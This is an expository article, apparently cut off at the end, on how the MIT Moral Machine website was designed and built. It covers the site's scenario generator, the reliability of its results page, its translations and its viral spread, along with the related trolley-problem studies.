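# How Sohan Dsouza and his colleagues designed and built the Moral Machine website

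## Why the Moral Machine was built, and what Dsouza did

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors see accidents that a driverless car cannot avoid and judge which outcome is more acceptable. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the MIT Media Lab built it, and researchers at the lab launched it on 23 June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

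A visitor to the Moral Machine in 2016 saw two drawings side by side and was asked what the self-driving car should do. In one scenario from Awad and colleagues' paper, the car's brakes have suddenly failed in front of a crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on one drawing and went on to the next scenario. The site offered no third choice, such as stopping. The blog post *Solve trolley problem scenarios with MIT's Moral Machine* quoted the site's instructions in October 2016: "As an outside observer, you judge which outcome you think is more acceptable." After 13 scenarios, the site showed a summary of the visitor's choices.

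### The trolley problem and the driverless car

These scenarios come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, including a famous one in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both cases trade one life for five, but most people would divert the trolley and most would not push the man, according to the studies that Awad (2017) brings together in *Moral Machine*, his MIT master's thesis. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, has a reason to do both. A follower of Kant would object that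 pushing the man uses him as a mere means. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to test their principles against their intuitions, and psychologists use them to find out which details change people's judgments.

With a driverless car, the decision moves to a different person and an earlier time. The bystander at the lever has a few seconds and one trolley. Whoever programs a car settles the matter in advance, for every car that runs the software. One of the site's makers gives an example in MIT Media Lab's *Your future car's moral compass*: the brakes fail, and the car will kill three pedestrians unless it swerves into a barrier and kills its passenger. The article then fills in the figures. Suppose the three are a male doctor, a female doctor and their dog, and the passenger is a female athlete. Suppose the pedestrians are jaywalking. Any of these details might change somebody's answer,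 and the Moral Machine's builders wanted to know which ones did, and by how much. (Critics doubt that the method can tell anyone much about real cars, a dispute that belongs with the site's data.)

### The paper the site was meant to accompany

The team planned the site as a companion to *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a paper for which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys on what people want a driverless car to do when it must harm someone. They first posted the paper in October 2015, and the journal *Science* published it in June 2016, on the day the Moral Machine opened. Jean-François Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics and Azim Shariff in the psychology department of the University of Oregon. Iyad Rahwan was at the Media Lab, where he supervised Awad's thesis.

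The three recruited about 1,900 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each 25 cents. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, the average approval rate was 23%.

Bonnefon and colleagues also surveyed people about buying the cars. Participants in one survey imagined themselves in the car with a relative. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the two of them was 19, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices to 21 with one. The researchers called this a social dilemma, because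 people approve of self-sacrificing cars and want others to buy them, but would rather not ride in one themselves. They added that if a law put buyers off, the delay in adopting a safer technology could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

However, the surveys varied only a few features of the accident, mainly how many people would die and who was in the car, and all the participants lived in one country. Bonnefon and colleagues ended with questions they had not tested, including whether cars should take age into account and how to reconcile moral values across cultures. The Moral Machine took up both. Visitors never choose which car they would buy, though, so the site broadened the moral question but did not test the social dilemma any further.

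### From a bakery to a personality quiz

Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, date the idea to about six months before the launch. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were discussing a follow-up to their paper at Flour Bakery, a few minutes from MIT's main building. Rahwan's notebook contains an early sketch of the concept. Six years after the launch, in the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad added that Rahwan had suggested a website because it would let them vary many features of an accident.

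Awad also recalled that from the start the team wanted both to collect data and for the public to notice that machines were beginning to make decisions with moral consequences. IBTimes UK's *Who dies?* quoted the site's statement of purpose, which similarly paired "building a crowd-sourced picture of human opinion" with the discussion of possible scenarios.

Rahwan brought the idea to Awad and Dsouza, who spent the next month trying out and refining several design concepts. They settled on a survey that put the visitor's experience first, encouraged sharing, and was modeled on personality quizzes. The quiz model explains much of the rest of the site. People take personality quizzes to learn about themselves and often share the results with friends, some of whom then take the quiz too. A survey that works the same way gains new participants through those who have already taken it.

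### Who did what

The *Nature* paper gives the most formal account of who did what. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research, and designed the experiment with Awad and Dsouza. Awad and Dsouza built the platform, collected the data, and helped with the analysis and writing. Ars Electronica, an arts organisation that exhibited the Moral Machine, credits Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff with the concept, Awad, Dsouza and Pai-Ju Chang with the development, and Danny Tang with assistance.

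In his thesis, Awad credits Chang, a lab mate, with "a significant contribution" to the site's development, but Chang is not an author of the *Nature* paper and is not listed among the people on the project's official page, MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine*.

Awad credits Dsouza more emphatically in his thesis, calling him "the main co-designer and co-developer" of the website and saying that the two of them wrote its technical description together. This is generous, since Awad was the one person who shared the job and had good reason to stress his own part. But he does not separate Dsouza's work from his own. Neither the thesis, nor the *Nature* paper, nor the account the two men wrote together identifies who programmed the scenario generator, who drew the characters or who designed the results page. Awad also discusses the choice of software without saying who made it. Dsouza's role in a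 later project is clearer. In his own MIT thesis, *Crowdsourcing moral psychology* (2021), he says that he built and deployed a ten-language survey tool for three classic trolley problems, following the Moral Machine's example.

Dsouza's background suited the project. He had worked as a software engineer, an operations analyst and a research engineer, and the MIT Media Lab's profile *Sohan Dsouza* lists crowdsourcing, virality and social mobilisation among his research interests. In 2012 he and Rahwan were on the team that won the US State Department's Tag Challenge, a contest to find five people in five cities within 12 hours from a single mug shot of each. The team found three of them, though none of its members was based in any of the cities. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt*, describe how the team used social media and a reward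 scheme that encouraged recruits to bring in more recruits.

### Why a paid survey would not do

After six Mechanical Turk surveys, the team built the Moral Machine instead of running a seventh with more questions because, according to Awad's thesis, the list of factors that might matter had grown long. It included whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether the car has to act or just carries on, whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal, and the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people at risk. Nine factors with two values each combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. When each side of a scenario can hold up to five characters from a cast of 20, the site's generator can produce about 26 million scenarios. Awad and colleagues argue that so many combinations require a larger sample than any conventional method could provide.

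That argument alone is weaker than it seems, because a researcher who varies all the factors at random can estimate the average effect of each one without showing most of the combinations to anybody. The team later analysed its own data this way. The stronger reason was that they wanted to compare countries, and each country needs its own estimates and therefore its own participants. Awad and colleagues point out that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult even for a simple survey, let alone one with nine factors.

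Awad also judged paying participants "prohibitively expensive", even on a reduced scale. If each run of 13 scenarios had earned a participant the 25 cents that the earlier surveys paid, the 39.61 million decisions would have cost about $760,000 in fees. That is a lot for an academic survey, though perhaps not unthinkable, and money alone would not have produced willing participants in 233 countries and territories.

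The team built a massive online experiment. Awad uses the term for web-based experiments that seek very large samples, often hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and run either on a social network such as Facebook or on a website designed to attract the public. Unlike analysis of the "big data" people leave behind online, such an experiment lets researchers control what each participant sees and assign it at random. It also costs little because participants are unpaid, but the researchers have little control over who takes part and how seriously they answer.

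### The requirements and the software

An experiment that pays nobody has to be worth a visitor's time, and worth passing on. The thesis sets out what this meant for the Moral Machine:

- The site had to be easy to enter, short and visually engaging, so that as many people as possible would get through as many scenarios as possible.
- It had to hold up a "personality mirror" to visitors, by summarising their choices and showing how they compared with other people's.
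- Visitors had to be able to put together their own scenarios, look at those of others, and comment on both.
- Sharing had to be easy, whether a visitor wanted to post a scenario of their own, one they had come across on the site, or their results.

The results page, which showed users a summary of their own choices, gave people a reason to take part, as the 25-cent payment had in the earlier surveys. The tools for building and discussing scenarios served the other aim, public debate, and had little to do with collecting data.

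In the interview, Awad said that expert feedback during the design phase helped make the site popular but also pushed the team into decisions that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment". The team would have liked to learn as much as possible about its participants, but it limited the number of questions and kept text to a minimum.

Awad submitted the thesis containing the list of requirements in May 2017, when the site had already drawn about three million users, so the list may make the plan look tidier than it was. He and Dsouza write elsewhere that they had intended "a mere companion survey", and the site crashed half an hour after it opened. They seem to have designed the site for sharing from early on, but without expecting nearly so much of it.

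The team wrote the site in Meteor, a framework for building web applications in the programming language JavaScript. According to the thesis, they chose it for its responsiveness, ready-made packages, dynamic scripting and templates, which let developers reuse one page layout with different contents. They used rapid prototyping, quickly building a rough working version and then improving it in rounds. They ran the application on computing power rented from a cloud hosting service and added a separate service to speed up delivery.

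Two other design choices made it easier for the site to spread. The layout adapted to phones, where two drawings would hardly fit side by side, so visitors switched between the two outcomes and then confirmed one. The pages also carried Open Graph tags and similar labels in their hidden code. Social networks take the title, picture and description they display with a link from these labels, so a shared result could appear in a friend's feed as a small illustrated panel.

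The published description gives little more detail than this. The thesis does not name the hosting companies or state how much capacity the team bought for the launch. The code that Awad and colleagues released with the *Nature* paper reproduces the paper's figures and tables, but their data statement does not mention the website's code. An outside programmer can therefore rerun the analysis but has to rely on the team's written description for how the site worked.

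## How the site generated its dilemmas

The team described the scenario generator, the program that put each dilemma together, more fully than any other part of the site. Awad and colleagues set out its rules in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, largely repeating what Dsouza and Awad had written for Awad's thesis. The rules are precise enough for others to rebuild the program, and *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) contains one reconstruction. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the same nine factors as the original generator to produce 10,000 scenarios for testing language models.

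In an interview with the mapping company HERE (2017), Dsouza said that the scenarios were "randomly generated within a set of constraints". Every scenario had failed brakes and two possible outcomes. According to the Moral Machine's instructions, the car can also sense roughly who is on the road and who is on board. The remaining details were chosen at random, within constraints that kept each scenario recognisable as a road accident and made most scenarios test one particular thing.

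### The characters and the session

The generator worked with 20 characters:

- **Adults, children and the elderly:** Man, Woman, Pregnant Woman, Boy, Girl, Baby in Stroller, Elderly Man, Elderly Woman
- **Body type:** Large Man, Large Woman, Male Athlete, Female Athlete
- **Occupation or status:** Male Executive, Female Executive, Male Doctor, Female Doctor, Homeless Person, Criminal
- **Pets:** Dog, Cat

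The characters Man and Woman are adults with no other distinguishing feature, and a Male Doctor does not count as a Man. This makes a scenario easy to store. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) represents each outcome as a row of character counts, so two elderly men are a 2 in the Elderly Man position.

Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve covered six dimensions, with two scenarios each for species, social value, gender, age, fitness and number of characters. The other was completely random, with one to five characters on each side in any combination. The order varied between sessions, so no dimension always came last, when visitors might be paying less attention. The site did all this automatically, and Rahwan (2018) writes in *Reporting Summary* that the researchers therefore did not know which visitors were getting which scenarios.

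### Who could face whom

For every dimension except number, the generator drew a group size from one to five and then drew that many pairs of characters from the dimension's own list. It could draw the same pair more than once. One member of each pair went to each side, so the two sides always had the same number of characters.

In the species dilemmas, either of the 2 pets could be paired with any of the 18 humans, which gives 36 pairs. A Dog might be paired with a Female Doctor or a Criminal.

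The team sorted nine characters into three levels of social value. Homeless Person and Criminal were low, Man and Woman were neutral, and Pregnant Woman, the two executives and the two doctors were high. The two characters in a pair had to come from different levels but did not have to share any traits.

Gender scenarios were stricter in that each of seven female characters could face only her male counterpart, so Girl, for example, faced only Boy. Pregnant Woman, Baby in Stroller, Homeless Person, Criminal and the two pets had no counterpart, so they never appeared in these scenarios.

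The site also used matched pairs for age and fitness, but held gender constant. It could pair a Boy with a Man or an Elderly Man, and a Man with an Elderly Man. It paired the female characters in the same way. The three fitness levels were Large Man, Man and Male Athlete, with female equivalents.

Matching matters because a visitor gives only one answer per scenario. If a Girl could face an Elderly Man in a gender scenario, a visitor who spared her might have been thinking of her age. When she faces a Boy, only gender differs. The characters in social value pairs can differ in other ways. Three of the five high-value characters are women, while Homeless Person and Criminal have no stated gender, so a visitor who spares a Female Doctor over a Criminal may be responding to her gender as well as her profession. A visitor who spares a Pregnant Woman may also be counting a second life.

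Because the site used three age levels, the same character could count as young on one side of an age scenario and old on the other. For example, one side could have a Boy and a Man, and the other a Man and an Elderly Man. Baby in Stroller, the youngest character, was not in any of the age pairs and appeared only in scenarios about species or number and in the random ones.

### The number of characters

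To test how the number of characters affected people's choices, the generator drew one to four characters from the whole cast and put the same group on each side. It then added one or more characters to one side, bringing that side to at most five. Awad and colleagues call this dimension "utilitarianism".

*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* explains an example record. The car is carrying a baby in a stroller, a Female Athlete, a Female Doctor and a Cat, and there is a barrier ahead. In the other lane, the same four characters and a Male Athlete are crossing legally on a green signal. The visitor chose to swerve, which spared the four passengers and killed the five pedestrians.

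Because every character on the smaller side has a double on the larger side, a visitor cannot prefer the smaller group for the kind of characters in it. Awad's thesis uses the economics term "Pareto dominates" for this relation between the two sides. As a result, these scenarios never made a visitor choose between two elderly people and one child. Among the 13 scenarios, only the random one could present that choice. The rule counts all characters, including pets, so the extra victim could be a Cat, and in some scenarios both groups consisted entirely of pets.

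### Where the characters were, and who had the green light

Once the generator had settled who was on each side, it added three further dimensions.

For each scenario, the site set which group would die if the car stayed on course and which would die if it swerved. Awad and colleagues required staying on course to be one of the two options in every scenario, because doing nothing is always possible.

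The site also determined who was in the car. Either side could be the passengers, with the other side on the crossing, or both sides could be pedestrians, which made three options. If there were passengers, a large concrete barrier stood in one lane, and hitting it would kill them. If everyone was on foot, an island divided the crossing into two halves, one for each group. The site never set passengers against passengers, because that would have needed a second car, a more complicated problem that the team left for later work.

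Finally, the generator chose one of three options for the crossing signals: no signals, one particular side crossing legally, or that side crossing illegally. When both sides were pedestrians, the other side got the opposite signal. Passengers had no signal, since they don't decide whether to cross. The team showed scenarios without signals more often than either of the other options, and had to correct for this when it estimated the effects.

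Together the three dimensions allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of any pair of groups. In the supplement's sample screen, a Female Doctor is crossing against the signal straight ahead of the car, and a Male Doctor is crossing with the signal in the other lane. If a visitor lets the car go straight on, the reason may have been that she was breaking the law, that the visitor did not want the car to swerve, or that she was a woman, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. The generator assigned lanes and signals separately from the characters, so other visitors saw the two doctors in each other's places, or with no signals at all. Over many answers, the analysts could separate the three influences.

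### From first draw to finished screen

The *Nature* paper's example, in which two elderly men and an elderly woman face a man, a woman and a boy, fits the rules for age exactly. The generator could have produced it as follows:

1. It takes up one of the session's two places for age.
2. It draws a group size of three.
3. It draws three pairs: Man and Elderly Man, Woman and Elderly Woman, Boy and Elderly Man. The Man, the Woman and the Boy form the younger side. Two Elderly Men and an Elderly Woman form the older side.
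4. It assigns the older side to the outcome in which the car stays on course.
5. It puts the younger side in the car and the older side on the crossing. Since the pedestrians are straight ahead, the barrier goes in the other lane.
6. It adds a crossing signal and makes it red for the pedestrians.

The site then drew each of the two outcomes in the visitor's browser, laying icons of the characters and movable objects over a fixed background picture that showed the car's course. The icons were vector graphics, which a computer stores as shapes and can redraw at any size. By combining a few backgrounds with a small set of icons, the site could show millions of scenarios.

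A skull marked each character who would die. Death was the only harm in Judge mode, where visitors chose the outcomes of generated scenarios. This kept the comparison simple, because visitors did not have to weigh injuries against deaths. People who built their own scenarios could also choose injury or an unknown outcome.

On a computer screen, the site randomly chose which outcome went on the left. If the swerving car had always been on the right, for example, a habit of clicking on one side could have looked like a moral preference. The data include a column for the position of each outcome, so researchers can check for such habits.

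A button under each picture opened a short description of the car's sudden brake failure while on autopilot, its course, any signals, the victims and what would happen to them. Visitors who did not open it had to work out from small stylised icons who was an executive and who was a criminal. The site recorded whether visitors had clicked the button.

After each choice, the site forced a short pause with an animation before the next scenario, because the team wanted visitors to clear their minds. The team's later analysis assumed that a person's answer to one scenario did not depend on the earlier ones. The pause may make that more likely, but it can hardly stop people from remembering their earlier choices and trying to be consistent.

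### How many scenarios there were

Awad and colleagues reached their figure of about 26 million scenarios by first counting the possible line-ups, meaning who is on each side before the generator adds lanes, passengers and signals.

Gender is small enough to work through in full. There are seven pairs to draw from, so a scenario with one character on each side has 7 possible line-ups. With two on each side, the generator can draw the same pair twice, in 7 ways, or two different pairs, in 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 ways, for a total of 28. In general, if order does not matter and repeats are allowed, there are C(n + k − 1, k) ways to draw k items from n kinds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For seven pairs, this gives:

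- one character on each side: C(7, 1) = 7
- two: C(8, 2) = 28
- three: C(9, 3) = 84
- four: C(10, 4) = 210
- five: C(11, 5) = 462

The sum is 791. Awad and colleagues reach the same figure by a shortcut. They add an eighth, empty pair and always draw five, which gives C(12, 5) = 792 possible draws. They then subtract the one draw in which all five pairs are empty. Age and fitness have six pairs each, so the same method gives C(11, 5) − 1 = 461 for each.

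| Dimension | Distinct line-ups | Share of total | Scenarios per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 193,038 | 13.6% | 2 |
| Social value | 58,547 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gender | 791 | 0.06% | 2 |
| Age | 461 | 0.03% | 2 |
| Fitness | 461 | 0.03% | 2 |
| Number of characters | 1,168,629 | 82.2% | 2 |
| Total | 1,421,927 | 100% | 12 |

Multiplying the total by the 18 versions gives 25,594,686. The fully random scenarios are not part of this figure.

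The number dimension accounts for 82% of the distinct scenarios but only 2 of the 13 places in a session. If the generator had picked from all 26 million scenarios with equal chances, a visitor would almost never have seen one about gender. Giving each dimension two places prevented this, but it also meant that the site covered the dimensions very unevenly. Each dimension received about two thirteenths of the 39.61 million decisions, or 6.1 million. That is an average of about 430 decisions for each of the 14,238 gender scenarios, but only about 0.3 for each of the 21 million number scenarios. The site could still measure how much numbers matter on average, even though it collected no answers for most individual number scenarios.

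The published counts contain some mistakes. Awad and colleagues count the fully random scenarios by squaring the number of groups that can stand on one side. With 20 characters, this gives (C(25, 5) − 1)² = 53,129² = 2,822,690,641. But they print 14,102,512,516, which the formula gives only for 24 characters. Awad's thesis has the same figure. Both texts list 20 characters and the data have 20 character columns, so the number may be left over from a draft with more characters.

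The 26 million is also slightly too high. The formula for the number dimension includes 53,129 line-ups in which neither side has an extra character, and without them the count is 1,115,500. The formula for social value counts some line-ups more than once. A Criminal and a Man facing a Male Doctor and a Male Executive look the same whichever way the generator paired the characters, but the formula counts the two pairings as different scenarios. Without the repeats, social value has 27,796 line-ups, and the overall total falls to about 24 million. These errors in describing the generator did not change what visitors saw, because it did not need the totals to work.

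### Why these factors

Dsouza told HERE that the variables came from three places. The number of people on each side came from the classic trolley problem. Whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians was specific to driverless cars. The other factors had made a difference in psychological studies in other settings, and the team wanted to know whether the same biases would appear with driverless cars. Awad gives an example in his thesis. Shallow and colleagues had found that people strongly preferred harm through inaction to harm through action when a human made the decision, but people might not feel the same when a machine made it.

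Age, gender and fitness were the most awkward choices. A visitor asked whether a car should spare a Large Man or a Male Athlete could easily conclude that someone was thinking of programming cars to tell them apart. Dsouza said, "We do not intend to suggest that these should play any role" in the moral decisions of driverless cars. The team included these traits to find out whether they swayed people's judgments.

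Awad's thesis is less clear-cut. He lists age, gender, fitness and social status among the factors to consider "when determining the appropriate outcome of a moral dilemma", and asks whether they might matter because they affect a person's chances of survival or value to society. That sounds more like an open moral question than a test for prejudice. In a footnote to the supplement, however, Awad and colleagues agree with Dsouza. They write that "social value" refers only to how people commonly perceive the characters, and that they do not suggest cars should discriminate on any of the site's classifications. Dsouza had drawn the same distinction in February 2017, more than a year before the paper came out, so he was not merely replying to critics of the published results.

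## What visitors could do, and how the site spread

After the thirteenth scenario, the site showed the visitor a results page, the "personality mirror" the team had planned. Awad describes a horizontal scale for each of the nine dimensions, with icons and labels at both ends. One slider marked how much the dimension had mattered to the visitor, and a second marked how much it mattered to the average user. The page also showed the characters the visitor had saved and killed most often. Buttons let the visitor share the results, copy a permanent link to them or try again.

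Another link, which Awad calls "ethically obligatory", let visitors withdraw their answers from the research. The team kept everyone else's answers by default, including those from unfinished sessions. The link was on the results page, so people who left after a few scenarios presumably never saw it.

### What two answers can tell a visitor

Awad's thesis gives no formula for the sliders. Instructions on a later version of the Moral Machine site say only that the summary reflects the "aggregated trend" of the visitor's responses in the session just played. The simplest calculation would be an average, which for gender would be the share of scenarios in which the visitor spared the female side.

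Each session had only two scenarios about gender, apart from whatever the random scenario added. Suppose that a visitor does not care about gender at all, so that each answer is as good as a coin flip. The possible results are:

- spares the women both times: ½ × ½ = ¼
- spares the men both times: ½ × ½ = ¼
- spares each once: ½

Half of all such visitors would therefore see their slider at one end of the scale, suggesting that they had chosen entirely by gender. Weighting the answers by the number of characters would not help, because any weighted average of two matching answers is still at the end of the scale.

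The same holds for species, social value, age, fitness and number of characters. A visitor with no preference on any of the six would see three sliders at an extreme on average, and in 63 out of 64 sessions would see at least one. Such a visitor could still be following a firm rule, like always keeping the car on course. The generator decided by chance which group was in the way, so that person's gender slider would also depend on chance.

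The results were also unreliable for visitors with mild preferences. A visitor who would spare the women six times out of ten would appear to favor them completely in 36% of sessions, and to favor men completely in 16%. For a visitor with no preference, combining three sessions would have cut the chance of a false extreme from 1 in 2 to 1 in 32, but the page covered only one session at a time. The slider for staying or swerving was more reliable because it used all 13 scenarios. A visitor with no preference would choose the same way ten or more times in only about 9% of sessions.

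*Solve trolley problem scenarios with MIT's Moral Machine* described the exercise as "really uncomfortable" and mentioned getting a "Most Killed Character" at the end. Its strategy was mostly to kill the people in the car, on the grounds that they should bear the risk. Under that rule, the most killed character depends largely on whom the generator happened to put in the car. This did not harm the published estimates, which pooled millions of answers, but the page gave individual visitors a much less reliable picture of themselves than its scales suggested.

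### Building and browsing scenarios

Design mode let visitors make their own dilemmas. They first chose one of three layouts: two groups of pedestrians, passengers who would die if the car stayed on course, or passengers who would die if it swerved. Then they could add a crossing signal in either color.

Visitors then picked characters for each outcome from a panel of icons. Characters died by default, but visitors could choose injury or an uncertain fate from a drop-down menu, and could give two characters in the same place different fates. So a visitor could ask whether a car should injure three adults to avoid killing one child, a question that never appeared in Judge mode. The visitor then gave the scenario a title and submitted it, or started over.

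Submitted scenarios went into Browse mode, a chronological gallery. Visitors could step forwards and backwards through it, and a later version had a button for jumping to a random scenario. Each scenario had a "Like" button, links for sharing and its own discussion thread.

Visitors could like a dilemma to show they found it interesting, and could explain their views in comments, but they could not vote on which outcome they preferred, so the creator never got a count of how many would swerve. Awad does not say why. Votes would have been hard to combine with the Judge data anyway, because creators chose their characters deliberately and visitors could choose which scenarios to open. Awad and colleagues left the data from Design and Browse modes out of the *Nature* paper.

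### The survey and the translations

About four months after launch, the team added an optional survey to the results page. It covered visitors' age, gender, income, education, and political and religious views. It also covered how willing they were to buy a self-driving car, whether they feared machines would get out of control, how far they could trust machines in the future, and whether they believed their decisions would be used to program real cars.

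Another part of the survey had nine sliders for visitors to show how much each dimension mattered to them. The team wanted to compare these stated preferences with visitors' choices in the scenarios. The team varied the order of the questions, and offered the survey to some visitors before they saw their results and to others afterwards, presumably in case the results influenced their answers.

But the sliders were already set to reflect the visitor's 13 choices, according to Fleischfresser's *How morally egalitarian are we?*, and visitors could then move them. So even people who took the survey before seeing their results got a hint of them. If the starting positions came from the same kind of average as the results page, many people with no view on gender had to drag a slider back from one end to say so.

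By the end of 2016 the team had also translated the site from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Two bilingual native speakers worked on each language, using forward and back translation, in which one person translates the text and another translates the result back into English so that the two English versions can be checked for changes in meaning. The team hoped to reach people who spoke no English, and to get more accurate judgments from those who spoke it as a second language.

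Back translation can catch errors, but a phrase may still have different moral overtones in different places. As another check, Awad and colleagues repeated their grouping of countries using only participants who had relied on the pictures and not opened the written descriptions. They found the same three groups.

### Classic mode and Dsouza's thesis

In June 2017 the team added Classic mode, which had three traditional trolley problems in sepia. According to Awad's thesis, the team added it to get data it could compare with earlier trolley studies, and to test whether the Moral Machine's results held outside the site's own scenarios.

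Visitors saw the three problems in random order, each with two pictures, a text and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Switch was the basic trolley problem, with a runaway boxcar, and Footbridge was the variant with the large man. In Loop, the side track led back towards the five people, and the boxcar stopped only because it hit the one person.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the resulting study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, in 2020. It used answers that 70,000 people gave up to March 2019, and included only visitors who had answered all three problems and only countries with at least 200 such visitors. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support for the sacrifice followed the same order in all 42 countries.

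Sample size mattered most for the small gap between Switch and Loop. An earlier project in 19 countries had found a statistically significant gap in only 11, and the typical sample in the other eight was fewer than 60 people per problem. The Footbridge figure is more surprising, because most people in older studies would not push the man. Awad and colleagues point to recent evidence that younger generations accept the sacrifice more readily, but they also say the makeup of their sample may explain the figure.

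Dsouza's 2021 thesis describes a tool that sounds very much like Classic mode, with the same number of languages and trolley problems. He writes that earlier researchers had often rewritten the dilemmas for each culture, which made their results hard to compare. His tool kept the scenarios and wording consistent around the world. He too concluded that people everywhere ranked the three problems in the same order. The thesis and the 2020 study probably describe the same project, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

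### How the site spread

The Moral Machine crashed thirty minutes after it opened on 23 June 2016, because news coverage of the paper in *Science* was bringing in far more visitors than the site could handle. Awad and Dsouza, who had built it, were flying to a conference on computational social science and could do nothing until they landed in Chicago. They began repairing the site in the taxi from the airport, using a mobile hotspot, and continued in the hotel lobby through the evening and for most of the next day.

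The team got the site more or less stable and spent the following months increasing its capacity. Links to it continued to circulate. MetaFilter, a community weblog, posted *The Moral Machine* (2016) on 8 August. Three days later, Boing Boing told readers in *Website asks you to think like a self-driving car* (2016) that by taking part they could affect who lives and who dies. Awad and Dsouza, however, write that as coverage grew, they did their best to explain that they were not recommending the data for training real cars.

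The biggest surge came in early October 2016, when the site reached the front page of Reddit twice. Many Redditors tried to turn their choices into rules, such as having passengers take on the risk, and some proposed whole lists in order of priority. Others asked why the car couldn't just stop.

The Reddit surge came before the survey, so the team has no demographic information about those visitors unless they came back. As a result, the survey data leave out much of the site's busiest early period. The surge also came before at least some of the translations.

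After that, the site went viral several more times. YouTubers with large followings, including Jacksepticeye, filmed themselves taking its thirteen-part quiz, which had no right answers. Awad and Dsouza noticed that these players grew more anguished as they went on, because each new scenario conflicted with the rules they had worked out for earlier ones.

The site was also very popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian-language social network. The team had made sharing buttons for particular languages, so the translations helped the site spread as well as helping visitors understand it. News coverage continued into the new year, and The Next Web published *MIT’s ‘Moral Machine’ wants you to decide who dies* (2017) on 16 January.

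### What the totals count

In February 2017, Dsouza told HERE that millions of users had assessed tens of millions of scenarios. More exact figures appeared later in Awad's thesis, the *Nature* paper and a report by the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT (KSJ, 2018) on a seminar Awad gave.

| Source | Decisions | People | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad, May 2017 | over 30 million | about 3 million users | over 160 countries |
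| Awad and colleagues, October 2018 | 39.61 million | 2.3 million respondents | 233 countries, dependencies or territories |
| KSJ, November 2018 | 40 million | more than 4 million users | 233 countries and territories |

A decision is one answer to one scenario, so a visitor who finished a session contributed 13. Awad and Dsouza say that the site collected 40 million decisions in 18 months, which means it reached that total around the end of 2017. Three quarters of them came in the first 11 months, and the monthly rate then fell by about half.

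The total number of people cannot have fallen from 3 million to 2.3 million, so "users" and "respondents" must mean different things. The *Nature* figures work out to about 17 decisions per respondent, which is more than one full session, while the other two sources give about ten per user, which is less than one. The larger counts may include people who opened the site but judged few scenarios or none. The safer number for the published experiment is 2.3 million people, of whom 492,921 completed the survey.

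The 233 places include dependencies such as overseas territories as well as sovereign states, of which the world has fewer than 200. The map in the *Nature* paper has a dot wherever even one person made a decision. Awad and colleagues compared only the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, where the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125.

### The site's later life

Anyone could compare countries using an online map that accompanied the *Nature* paper. A copy of this tool, the Moral Machine Results Visualizer, is hosted under Dsouza's name. Clicking on a country shows its results on the nine dimensions, with the world average in gray, and clicking on a second country compares the two. The map partly resembles the original results page, with a country in place of the visitor, but most countries' results are based on far more than two answers per dimension.

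Ars Electronica also exhibited a version of the Moral Machine in which museum visitors answered the dilemmas and could then compare their results with other people's. In *Researchers want to use this tool*, the Berlin museum Futurium sends readers to the website to make the 13 decisions themselves.

The research moved to Germany, where Rahwan had a post at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin by January 2020. The later site's consent text describes the study as a project of that institute. According to the text, the site uses visitors' IP addresses to work out their country or region, only a few researchers can see the addresses, and the institute will delete the link between addresses and decisions within two years of the study's end. Visitors can still withhold their answers.

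The later site also had a survey about the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Visitors could say how much each of eight factors should count in deciding which patients get a ventilator. The factors included patients' chance of recovery, their ability to pay, when they arrived and whether they had made sacrifices to help fight the virus. One option was a random lottery. A second set of seven questions was about taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

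Visitors answered on scales from "should not be considered" to "should be considered", so they could reject a factor outright, which the car scenarios never allowed. They could also suggest their own strategy in a comment box.

In September 2026, the MIT Media Lab's project page still invited people to visit the Moral Machine and linked to it. The link alone does not show that the site was still working or collecting data.

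## How design choices shaped the data

The main results of the Moral Machine are nine numbers, one for each dimension. Each is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability that a visitor spares a group when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Pr(visitor spares the group, if it is the younger one) − Pr(visitor spares the group, if it is the older one)

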